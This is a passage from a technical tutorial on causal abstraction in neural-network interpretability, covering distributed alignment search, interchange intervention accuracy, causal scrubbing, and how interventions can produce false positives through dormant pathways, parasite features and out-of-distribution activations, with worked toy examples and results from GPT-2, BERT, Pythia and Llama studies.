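which is positive once $p$ exceeds $199q$. On (200, 0, 1, 0), for example, $Y$ is 0.01, so the network answers "not alike" even though both pairs differ. Changing the weights from −0.99 to −0.999 would raise the limit from 199 to 1,999. But with weights of exactly −1, the network could no longer detect that only one pair differs.

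The algorithm therefore has a limited range of invariance. The rule that $C$ depends on whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree holds as long as neither difference is more than 199 times the other. A tester who used only 0s and 1s would get a perfect result and miss this limit.

A different problem arises if we set $(h_1, h_2)$ to (3, 3) and $(h_3, h_4)$ to (0, 0). The units in each pair are equal, so both pairs count as matching under the alignment, and the algorithm outputs "alike". But $p$ is 6 and $Y$ is 6 − 5.94 = 0.06, so the network outputs "not alike". The patterns (0, 0) and (3, 3) both stand for "same" but have different effects, which violates conditional irrelevance.

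No input produces (3, 3), because at least one of the two units is always zero. The definition of constructive abstraction is meant to cover only activations that the network reaches on some input. *Causal Abstraction* describes how to build this limit into $\pi_X$ by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs, matching each activation pattern with the value of $X$ that occurs with it, and leaving all other patterns undefined. If the same pattern occurs with two different values of $X$, the alignment fails immediately.

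We could also repair the match by counting the first pair as matching only when $h_1 + h_2 = 0$. Then (3, 3) means "different", and the network's answer is correct. This rule gives the same result as the original on every pattern an input can produce, so we cannot determine which rule is right by patching between real inputs.

### Distributed alignment search

The hand-built network keeps each comparison in its own units, so the alignment is easy to find. A smaller example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows what happens when the units mix two variables. The network decides whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

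$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

A positive $O$ means yes, and the network is right on all four inputs. Suppose we guess that $h_1$ holds $x_1$. We run the network on (0, 1) and patch in $h_1$ from (1, 1). If the guess is right, the answer should change to yes. But $h_1$ becomes 0.60, $h_2$ stays at 0.94, and $O$ is −0.26, so the answer is still no.

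If we undo the rotation, the two coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the other run gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, and $O$ is 0.08, so the answer is yes. The network keeps the two inputs separate, but along directions that don't line up with its units.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance:

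1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a layer and position in the network, and the number of dimensions, $k$, that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Rotate both vectors.
4. Replace $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run on the base input.
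6. Make the matching intervention on the algorithm, and compare its output with the network's.
7. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's output more like the algorithm's. Keep the network's own weights fixed.
8. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then test the rotation on new pairs.

If the $k$ columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the chosen subspace, steps 3 to 5 amount to

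$$h' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b).$$

With a single column $w$, this is the usual edit that sets the component along $w$ to a chosen value, but here the value comes from the source input.

The share of tests in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts is the interchange intervention accuracy. For interventions drawn from a distribution $P$, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{i \sim P}\big[\text{output of } \tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{output of } \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big].$$

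*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models choose pronouns, notes that the standard version requires a manual search over the size $k$. A variant called boundless distributed alignment search also learns $k$. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) raises a larger difficulty. The researcher must propose a complete algorithm before studying the network, so the method only works for tasks that someone can fully specify.

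### The comparison task in a trained network

In 2023 Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task. They represented each object as a random vector and tested the network on objects it had not seen in training. The network solved the task perfectly. They compared three hypotheses about its first layer.

| Variables in the hypothesised algorithm | Accuracy with a learned rotation | Best group of units found by search | Unrotated alignment closest to the learned one |
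|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Chance is about 0.50. The top two hypotheses can both be true, because dropping $B_2$ from the full algorithm leaves the algorithm with only $B_1$. The full algorithm got its perfect score in a layer of 16 units, with 8 rotated dimensions for each comparison. With one dimension for each, it scored 0.88. In the second layer, no rotation scored above 0.67, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

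These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the same patches used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. Later work tests on patches not used in training, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. As a control, Geiger and colleagues tried to align the algorithm with untrained networks. Accuracy did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high score is therefore more convincing when the search covered few dimensions.

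They also checked whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" stored the objects themselves. If it did, a second rotation inside that subspace should be able to isolate the first object. The best attempt scored 0.51, so the network seems to have stored the relation without the objects.

The same check gave the opposite result for a language model. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. They tested an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation, and it reached an accuracy of 1.00 in layer 9. But a second rotation split the entailment subspace into the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. Transferring both words from one run to another also transfers the relation between them,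 so the perfect score did not show that BERT had computed the relation by that layer.

### What a score of 90% means

An interchange intervention accuracy of 90% means that the algorithm correctly predicts the patched network's answer for 90% of the chosen combinations of inputs and interventions. To judge whether that is high, we have to compare it with the accuracy of a useless alignment.

In the same-or-different task, suppose each pair matches half the time. Half of all random swaps of $B_1$ then replace a value with the same value, so the answer should not change. A part of the network that has no effect gets these right and scores 50%. If an alignment scores 90% and gets all of the no-change swaps right, it succeeds on 80% of the swaps that should change the answer. In the task of deciding whether two inputs are both 1, only a quarter of swaps should change the answer, so an alignment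 with a part that has no effect scores 75%. A score of 90% could then mean success on only 60% of those swaps. Reporting accuracy on them separately would avoid the problem.

An average can also hide a clear boundary between inputs where the hypothesis works and inputs where it fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate

$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3,$$

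where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are comparisons between input tokens, each true half the time. At one position in layer 7, distributed alignment search seemed to find $o_5$ with an accuracy of about 0.78. Li and colleagues then grouped the inputs so that swaps within a group nearly always gave the predicted answer. In one group "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, so $o_5$ was simply equal to $o_3$, and in the other it was true.

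We would expect this pattern if the position held only $o_3$. Copying $o_3$ from another input gives the wrong answer only when the copied $o_3$ is false and the two inputs disagree about "$o_1$ and $o_2$". That happens for 0.5 × 0.375, or about 19%, of random pairs, so the score would be 81%, close to the observed score.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
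2. Find a candidate alignment.
3. Group inputs whose activations can be swapped in both directions with the predicted results.
4. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new input, and examine which features it relies on.

Based on the groups, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was added to the algorithm as a separate variable, and distributed alignment search then found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere in layer 7. Repeating the procedure on a weaker, earlier signal for this variable revealed $o_1$. This partly answers the objection that researchers need to know the whole algorithm in advance, although the example is a toy task with a known formula.

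*Approximate abstraction* generalises the accuracy score. It replaces the requirement that the two sides of the commuting condition be equal with a measure of how similar they are:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big].$$

The researcher chooses the similarity measure $\mathrm{Sim}$, the distribution of interventions $P$, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$, such as the average or the worst case. The algorithm is an $\eta$-approximate abstraction if the value of $\mathbb{S}$ for the similarity scores over $P$ is above a cutoff $\eta$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the average.

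These choices can change the conclusion. In an example from *Causal Abstraction*, a simplified model predicts the last digit of a sum by adding the last digits of the two numbers. It correctly gives 5 for 12 + 13, but gives 12 instead of 2 for 17 + 15. If all last digits are equally likely, the model is exactly right 55% of the time, its average error is 4.5, and its worst error is 10. For a safety question about rare failures, the worst error might matter more than the average.

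Even a score of 100% doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is a valid abstraction, because the score compares only final outputs. Erik, a researcher who compared several of these tests in a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the algorithm can include invented steps as long as they never affect its answer. For instance, we could add a variable that feeds into nothing and align it with a unit that has no effect on the network's output, and the score would stay at 100%. The proof that a perfect score implies a valid abstraction covers only algorithms with one intermediate variable.

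Testers also need to patch several variables at once. Suppose a network computes the same calculation five times and outputs the majority answer. Patching any single copy never changes the output. An explanation that assigns five different, incorrect roles to the copies will pass single-variable tests as long as changing any one role does not change the explanation's predicted output. Patching three copies together can reveal the error, because three copies form a majority.

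### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used distributed alignment search on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, so Llama might answer by moving six steps around a circle of twelve months. Or it might compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

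The search found the starting month and the number of months to add at the last position in the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18. Interchange intervention accuracy there was over 95%, and the results for weekdays and hours were similar. Just after this MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while accuracy for the answer reached 100%. So Llama seems to combine the two inputs in this MLP.

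We cannot tell from these scores which algorithm Llama uses, since both algorithms take the same inputs and give the same month. To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues patched activations between tasks. If Llama computes an ordinary sum, patching in activations from "6+8=" should make it answer "February" to a question about months. This worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without patching. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" should change the answer to an addition problem to 14. These patches gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made Llama output a month.

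Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, yet they produced different numbers when patched into addition problems, which the ordinary sum also explains but the circular account does not. For month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month.

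The evidence for ordinary addition is convincing because the patches produced specific answers that the circular account would not predict. But many patches failed, so the addition account is incomplete. Months do have a circular representation, which probes could find at the month's position in the prompt. At the last position, however, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition had taken place.

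### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesised algorithm by making only changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is correct. For example, when the network that compares two pairs receives the input (1, 0, 1, 1), scrubbing replaces the first hidden pair with one from a random input whose first two values also differ from each other. It replaces the second hidden pair with one from a random input whose last two values also match each other. It also replaces everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from random inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the answer stays "not alike".

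This is mainly a test of conditional irrelevance. Unlike an interchange intervention, it never changes $B_1$ from "different" to "same" to see whether the answer changes as predicted. But it can mix more inputs, because it makes a separate copy of each unit for every path from the input to the output. The computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Erik describes an explanation that passes causal scrubbing but fails under interchange interventions. It has one variable for every part of the network, and each variable just stores everything it receives. Every detail therefore counts as relevant, so scrubbing can't replace any value with a different one, and the output stays the same. The explanation fails under interchange interventions because they compare its answer with the network's, and it never computes an answer.

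The methods can also disagree because standard causal scrubbing compares average outputs. Suppose a network outputs 1 on one input and 0 on another, and scrubbing swaps the two outputs. The average is 0.5 before and after, so the hypothesis passes even though it was wrong about both inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each case separately, so these errors can't cancel.

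## How an intervention can create the effect it seems to reveal

An interchange intervention counts as a success whenever the network gives the predicted answer, no matter how the edit produced it. An edit can therefore score well by making the network do something it never does on ordinary inputs.

The formula for patching from a source activation $h_s$ into a base activation $h_b$ shows how this can happen. For a single direction $w$, it is

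$$h' = h_b + (w\cdot h_s - w\cdot h_b)\,w.$$

The direction $w$ has two roles here. The dot products measure how much the two inputs differ along $w$, and the last $w$ is the direction in which the patch adds that difference to the base activation. So the patch works if $w$ overlaps with one direction along which the inputs differ and with another that affects the output, even if those two directions are completely unrelated.

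### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden units. On an input $x$, the units are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so the network copies its input through $h_3$. $h_1$ also holds the input but is disconnected, meaning it does not affect the output. $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were anything else.

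Now let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, and patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) differ by 4 in $h_1$, and the patch adds half of this difference to $h_1$ and half to $h_2$. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching $h_3$ would give the same output, but patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone would not change the output.

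Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them, but earlier work found that it contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in this MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to) just after layer 8. They patched along these directions between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name.

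They also split each direction into two parts. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the MLP's output. The connected part of the MLP direction is what remains after removing the part that lies in those dimensions. For the residual stream, the connected part is the part that the name movers read.

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference (%) | Patches that changed the answer (%) |
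|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its connected part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its connected part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction in its hidden units, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore very weak evidence of what the layer learned in training. Makelov and colleagues expect one in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the MLP's hidden units carry the signal from its input and its output weights can produce output in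 almost any direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda got similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one learned direction changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but patching only the connected part of that direction didn't, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also found that ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one weight matrix, is nearly equivalent to an edit along a single direction in layers 20 to 35, and that this edit fails almost completely without its disconnected part. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

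### Whether a dormant pathway is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. Inputs produce only a limited set of activations, and there is no reason why the directions in which those activations vary should be exactly the ones that affect the next layer.

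They illustrate this with $h_3$, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-unit network. The output stays the same when $h_3$ rises by 2 and $h_2$ falls by 1. The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With only the connected part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject $h_3$.

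However, this calculation leaves the connected part at its original short length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and if we rescale the connected part to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patch gives 5 again. The same is true of the connected part of the "illusory" direction. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects that output, and every connected part points along it. We therefore can't use the toy network to tell whether the test is fair. The MLP in GPT-2 writes 768 numbers, so the test can at least give different results for different directions there.

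Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They regard a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components normally share such a task, and that three with this much influence would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also note that the logit difference can make a trivial change look large, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. This objection is weaker here, because the average logit difference in the experiment was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was learned from one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it only had to return the source's answer.

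The two groups agree about most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search for the order of the names, they got an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden units. They disagree about how to describe a direction like the one in the MLP. In the three-unit network, let $m = h_1 + h_2$ and $k = h_1 - h_2$. The output is then

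$$y = m - k + h_3,$$

and on every ordinary run this is $x - x + x$. In these variables, $m$ really does affect the output, but $k$ normally cancels its effect. Wu and colleagues think that interpretability methods should be able to find structure of this kind. Makelov and colleagues accept that the description is legitimate in the toy network, but find it implausible that MLP after MLP in a language model contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Geiger later became a co-author of the published version of their paper.

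This argument is an inference from Woodward's and Cartwright's definitions, which neither side appeals to. The equation $y = m$ holds on every ordinary run, which is Cartwright's premise, and it still holds whatever value we give $m$. The network is linear, so her theorem applies, and $m$ is a cause of $y$. It also meets Woodward's minimal criterion. The patch breaks his conditions only if we describe it as an intervention on $h_1$, because its effect goes through $h_2$ and bypasses $h_1$.

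The causal tests here correctly show that $m$ affects the output. The mistake is to infer that $m$ is how the network gets its answer. Setting $m$ and $h_3$ together shows the difference. If they were two copies of one stored value, setting both to 5 would give an output of 5, but the output is 5 − 1 + 5 = 9.

### Parasite features

A dormant pathway links two directions that the network doesn't otherwise use for the task. Sutter and colleagues show that a patch can also link directions the network normally uses, including directions that belong to different concepts. They define the two kinds of direction as follows.

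- A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some feature. There is a threshold $\delta > 0$ such that activations with the feature all lie above $\delta$ along this direction, and those without it all lie below $-\delta$.
- A *steering direction* controls some output. Pushing the activation past a threshold along it reliably produces one output, and pushing it past the opposite threshold produces the other.

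A feature found with an alignment map is a parasite feature if the map uses a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction, even though the two directions are causally independent in the network.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, $(g, n)$. The first, $g$, is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and no later computation uses it. The second, $n$, controls the verb, which is plural when $n$ is above 0. The base sentence is about a man and has the state (−1, −0.3), and the source sentence is about a woman and has the state (1, −0.3). Both take a singular verb.

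Now patch along the 45-degree direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The base's component is $-1.3/\sqrt{2}$ and the source's is $0.7/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference is $2/\sqrt{2}$. Writing it back along the same direction adds 1 to each coordinate:

$$(-1, -0.3) + (1, 1) = (0,\ 0.7).$$

The verb becomes plural, although neither sentence needed a plural one. A researcher testing the false hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs would count this as a success.

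This patch only needs a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can find parasite features if the gap along the discriminative direction is large compared with the values along the steering direction, and if inputs of the same class don't vary too much. Other invertible linear maps need less, because they can read along one direction and write along another:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)\,u.$$

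With $r = (1, 0)$ and $u = (1, 0.5)$, the same patch gives (1, 0.7). By making the second component of $u$ large enough, we could turn even a tiny difference in gender into a large change in number.

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the whole activation vector, applied a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and patched one of them. They trained these maps on the false rule about gender and verbs in Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". On 50 new pairs, changing the gender reliably shifted the model towards the other verb form. Plain rotations did this less consistently.

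The experiment was repeated in two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the patch multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the other one by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so allowing only rotations would not have been a safeguard.

The second task is more worrying because, unlike the rule about verbs, its hypothesis is plausible. The hypothesis is that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the carry in an earlier benchmark, but the slightly more flexible map found it with at least 96.6% accuracy.

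Sutter and colleagues ran three checks on this result.

They trained the map to use the carry to change the answer by the wrong amount, using each whole number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Each of these nine shifts worked at least 96.6% of the time.

They set the two coordinates to values across the plane and recorded how the output changed. The ordinary prompts all lay in a region where the output didn't change. Prompts with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, where singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

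Removing the two dimensions lowered Llama's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

The removal is the weakest of these checks. As Sutter and colleagues note, other components may compensate, and 98.8% is more than two standard deviations below the random removals. The wrong amounts are a much stronger check. A search that succeeds for every number from 1 to 9 would very probably succeed for 10 whether or not Llama uses a carry there. The high accuracy is therefore hardly any evidence that Llama has a carry. Llama may still have one, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that it might be represented nonlinearly.

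Woodward's conditions show what is wrong with the 45-degree patch, though this is again an inference, since Sutter and colleagues don't discuss them. If X is gender, the edit is fat-handed, because its entire effect on the verb goes through $n$. If X is the sum $g + n$, the edit is a proper intervention on X, but conditional irrelevance fails. The states (1, −0.3) and (0, 0.7) have the same sum, 0.7, but one takes a singular verb and the other takes a plural.

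Cartwright's theorem is about equations that are already true when the system runs normally. This premise rules out "feminine subjects take plural verbs" without any patching, because the rule is false of the source sentence itself. If a researcher patches from one woman to another, the rule predicts a plural verb, but the verb stays singular. The scoring hid this mismatch because, in the agreement task, Sutter and colleagues trained such pairs to produce no change, so it did not count against the map. Their proof similarly shows that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the network's outputs already matched it.

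The premise also rules out using the carry to add 1 to 9, but not the carry itself, since a carry does add 10 to the answer in every ordinary sum. Researchers will want to test hypotheses that are true equations, and the premise gives no protection in those cases.

### Activations the network never produces

Patching combines part of one activation with part of another, and the result may be an activation that no input produces. Suppose the activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that a box aligned with the axes is the only convex shape for which combining coordinates in this way never gives a point outside the shape.

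In the same paper, Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with natural ones to find out how often this happens in practice. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance each point must move to turn one cloud of points into another. As a baseline, they measured this distance between two sets of natural activations. They tried three methods on language models: adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features), and distributed alignment search. For all three, the distance between edited and natural activations was larger than the baseline.

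Such a divergence is not necessarily a problem. Grant and colleagues call it harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, for example because the output depends only on a coordinate's sign and the edit doesn't change the sign. But whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because an edit that doesn't change the final answer can still invalidate a conclusion about an intermediate layer.

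The harmful kind activates what they call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs. In their example, an activation with four coordinates feeds three ReLU units, and the network answers "class A" if the sum of the units is positive:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

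Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The first activates only $u_1$ and the second only $u_2$. Class B's two natural activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 0 and $u_3$ is 0.5. The network now outputs "class A", as intended, but only because of $u_3$, which no natural input activates.

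Such an edit can also have side effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to the network, along with a context signal that favours C. The edited activation switches to class C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas natural activations never switch while the signal is below 1. A test that used only signals of 0.75 or less would miss this difference.

They also moved the edited activation to the nearest blend of the two class-A activations. The output was then no longer "class A", which they take as confirmation that the divergence had caused the effect. But that blend is the average of the two, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A even though both activations are class A. Better evidence for this is that $u_3$ is never active on natural inputs.

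Their remedy is to train the alignment map to stay close to natural activations. For each patch, they collect natural activations that already have the values the patched one is supposed to have, and average them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. The extra term in the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h_{CL}).$$

On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Another version of the penalty, applied only to the dimensions aligned with the algorithm's variables, was tested on an artificial task with ten classes. Divergence in the two feature dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The alignments also transferred better to classes not used in training.

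Grant and colleagues say that smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and that the penalty suppresses both harmless and harmful divergence. The ReLU example also suggests that an average of natural activations isn't always a good target, because it may not behave like any of them.

On all ordinary runs of the ReLU network, the sum is positive exactly when the input is in class A, so Cartwright's premise holds. Her theorem doesn't apply, though, because it covers only linear systems. In a linear network, a unit can't have one weight on natural activations and another outside them. The edited activation and the natural ones all count as "class A", but they act through different units and respond differently to the context signal. Woodward's conditional irrelevance therefore fails, as it did for the pattern (3, 3) in the network that compares two pairs.

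### Checks that expose a false positive

One check is to split the direction into parts and patch each part separately. Another is to test whether natural changes move the output the same way. At the input, a researcher can replace "man" with "woman" and see whether the verb changes. Inside the network, they can patch the whole activation, which transfers exactly what the network computed. A third check is to measure how far the edited activation is from normal ones. The worked examples show that none of these checks is enough by itself.

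| Example | Patching the parts separately | Patching the whole activation | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-unit network | Exposes it: $h_1$ and $h_2$ have no effect alone. | Misses it: the output is 5 either way. | Exposes it: $h_2$ is 2 but is normally always 0. |
| 45-degree patch | Exposes it: $g$ and $n$ have no effect alone. | Exposes it: the verb stays singular. | Exposes it: $g$ is 0 but is normally −1 or 1. |
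| Linear map that reads $g$ and writes $n$ | Exposes it, as above. | Exposes it, as above. | May miss it: (1, 0.7) is a normal state for "the women". |
| ReLU network | Unclear: the answer changes only if three coordinates change together. | Misses it: a class-A activation also gives "class A". | Exposes it: $u_3$ is normally never active. |

In a real network, splitting a direction is easiest just before a weight matrix, where the researcher can calculate which part the matrix ignores. Wu and colleagues point out that a genuine direction may also lose some of its effect when that part is removed. A fall in effect from 46.7% to 13.5% is suspicious, but a fall from 140.7% to 127.5% isn't.

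Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation has the opposite effect. For the MLP in GPT-2, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer −8%, so the rest must contribute about −55%. By the same measure, even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation.

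Such results are common. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of distributed alignment search is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, although researchers have taken it as a sign that the method isolates concepts more cleanly. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned at the last step before the output shifted the model's classification of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

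Grant and colleagues suggest measuring distance by taking the natural activations closest to the edited one and finding the main directions in which they vary. The part of the edit that lies outside those directions is the divergence, and the researcher can test whether it affects the output. The natural activations should come from inputs that match the intended result in every other respect. If the patch was supposed to change only a singular subject's gender, "the woman" is the right comparison, and (1, 0.7) is no longer normal.

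When the direction comes from a search, running the same search where it should fail is also a useful check. Makelov and colleagues did this by giving an MLP random weights, and Sutter and colleagues did it by making a carry add 3 instead of 10. If the search does about as well there, its success on the real hypothesis is weak evidence about the network.

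## How flexible the mapping from network to algorithm may be

The more flexible the alignment map between a network and an algorithm, the easier the test is to pass, and with no limit on flexibility it is almost impossible to fail. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, including that the network solves the task, for every algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible map matches it perfectly to the network. With that map, every patch between real inputs gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

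### How a lookup table can pass the test

To see how the proof works, suppose a network has memorised the answers to four versions of the same-or-different task. Its first hidden unit holds the input's number, and its second holds the stored answer, +1 for "alike" and −1 for "not alike". The output depends only on the sign of the second unit, so the network never compares anything.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Hidden units | Answer |
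|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | (1, 1) | Alike |
| 2 | Different | Same | (2, −1) | Not alike |
| 3 | Same | Different | (3, −1) | Not alike |
| 4 | Different | Different | (4, 1) | Alike |

The false hypothesis is that the network computes whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and then checks $B_1$ against the second pair. We can build a map that confirms this hypothesis.

1. Re-describe the activation for input $n$ as $(n, n)$. The first coordinate stands for $B_1$, where 1 and 3 mean "same" and 2 and 4 mean "different". The second coordinate stands for nothing, but it still identifies the input.
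2. Patch the first coordinate from input 1 into input 2. The result, (1, 2), describes none of the four activations. There are twelve such mixtures.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer for each mixture. For (1, 2), the first pair is now "same" and the second pair of input 2 is also "same", so the answer should be "alike".
4. Let the map translate each mixture back into an unused activation that produces this answer. For (1, 2), we can use (12, 1).

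The network reads the 1 in the second unit and outputs "alike", as predicted. The other eleven mixtures also produce the predicted outputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. We could confirm a different algorithm just by relabeling the first coordinate and changing some of the +1s and −1s in the fourth step, because the map carries out the whole algorithm and the network only reads out the result.

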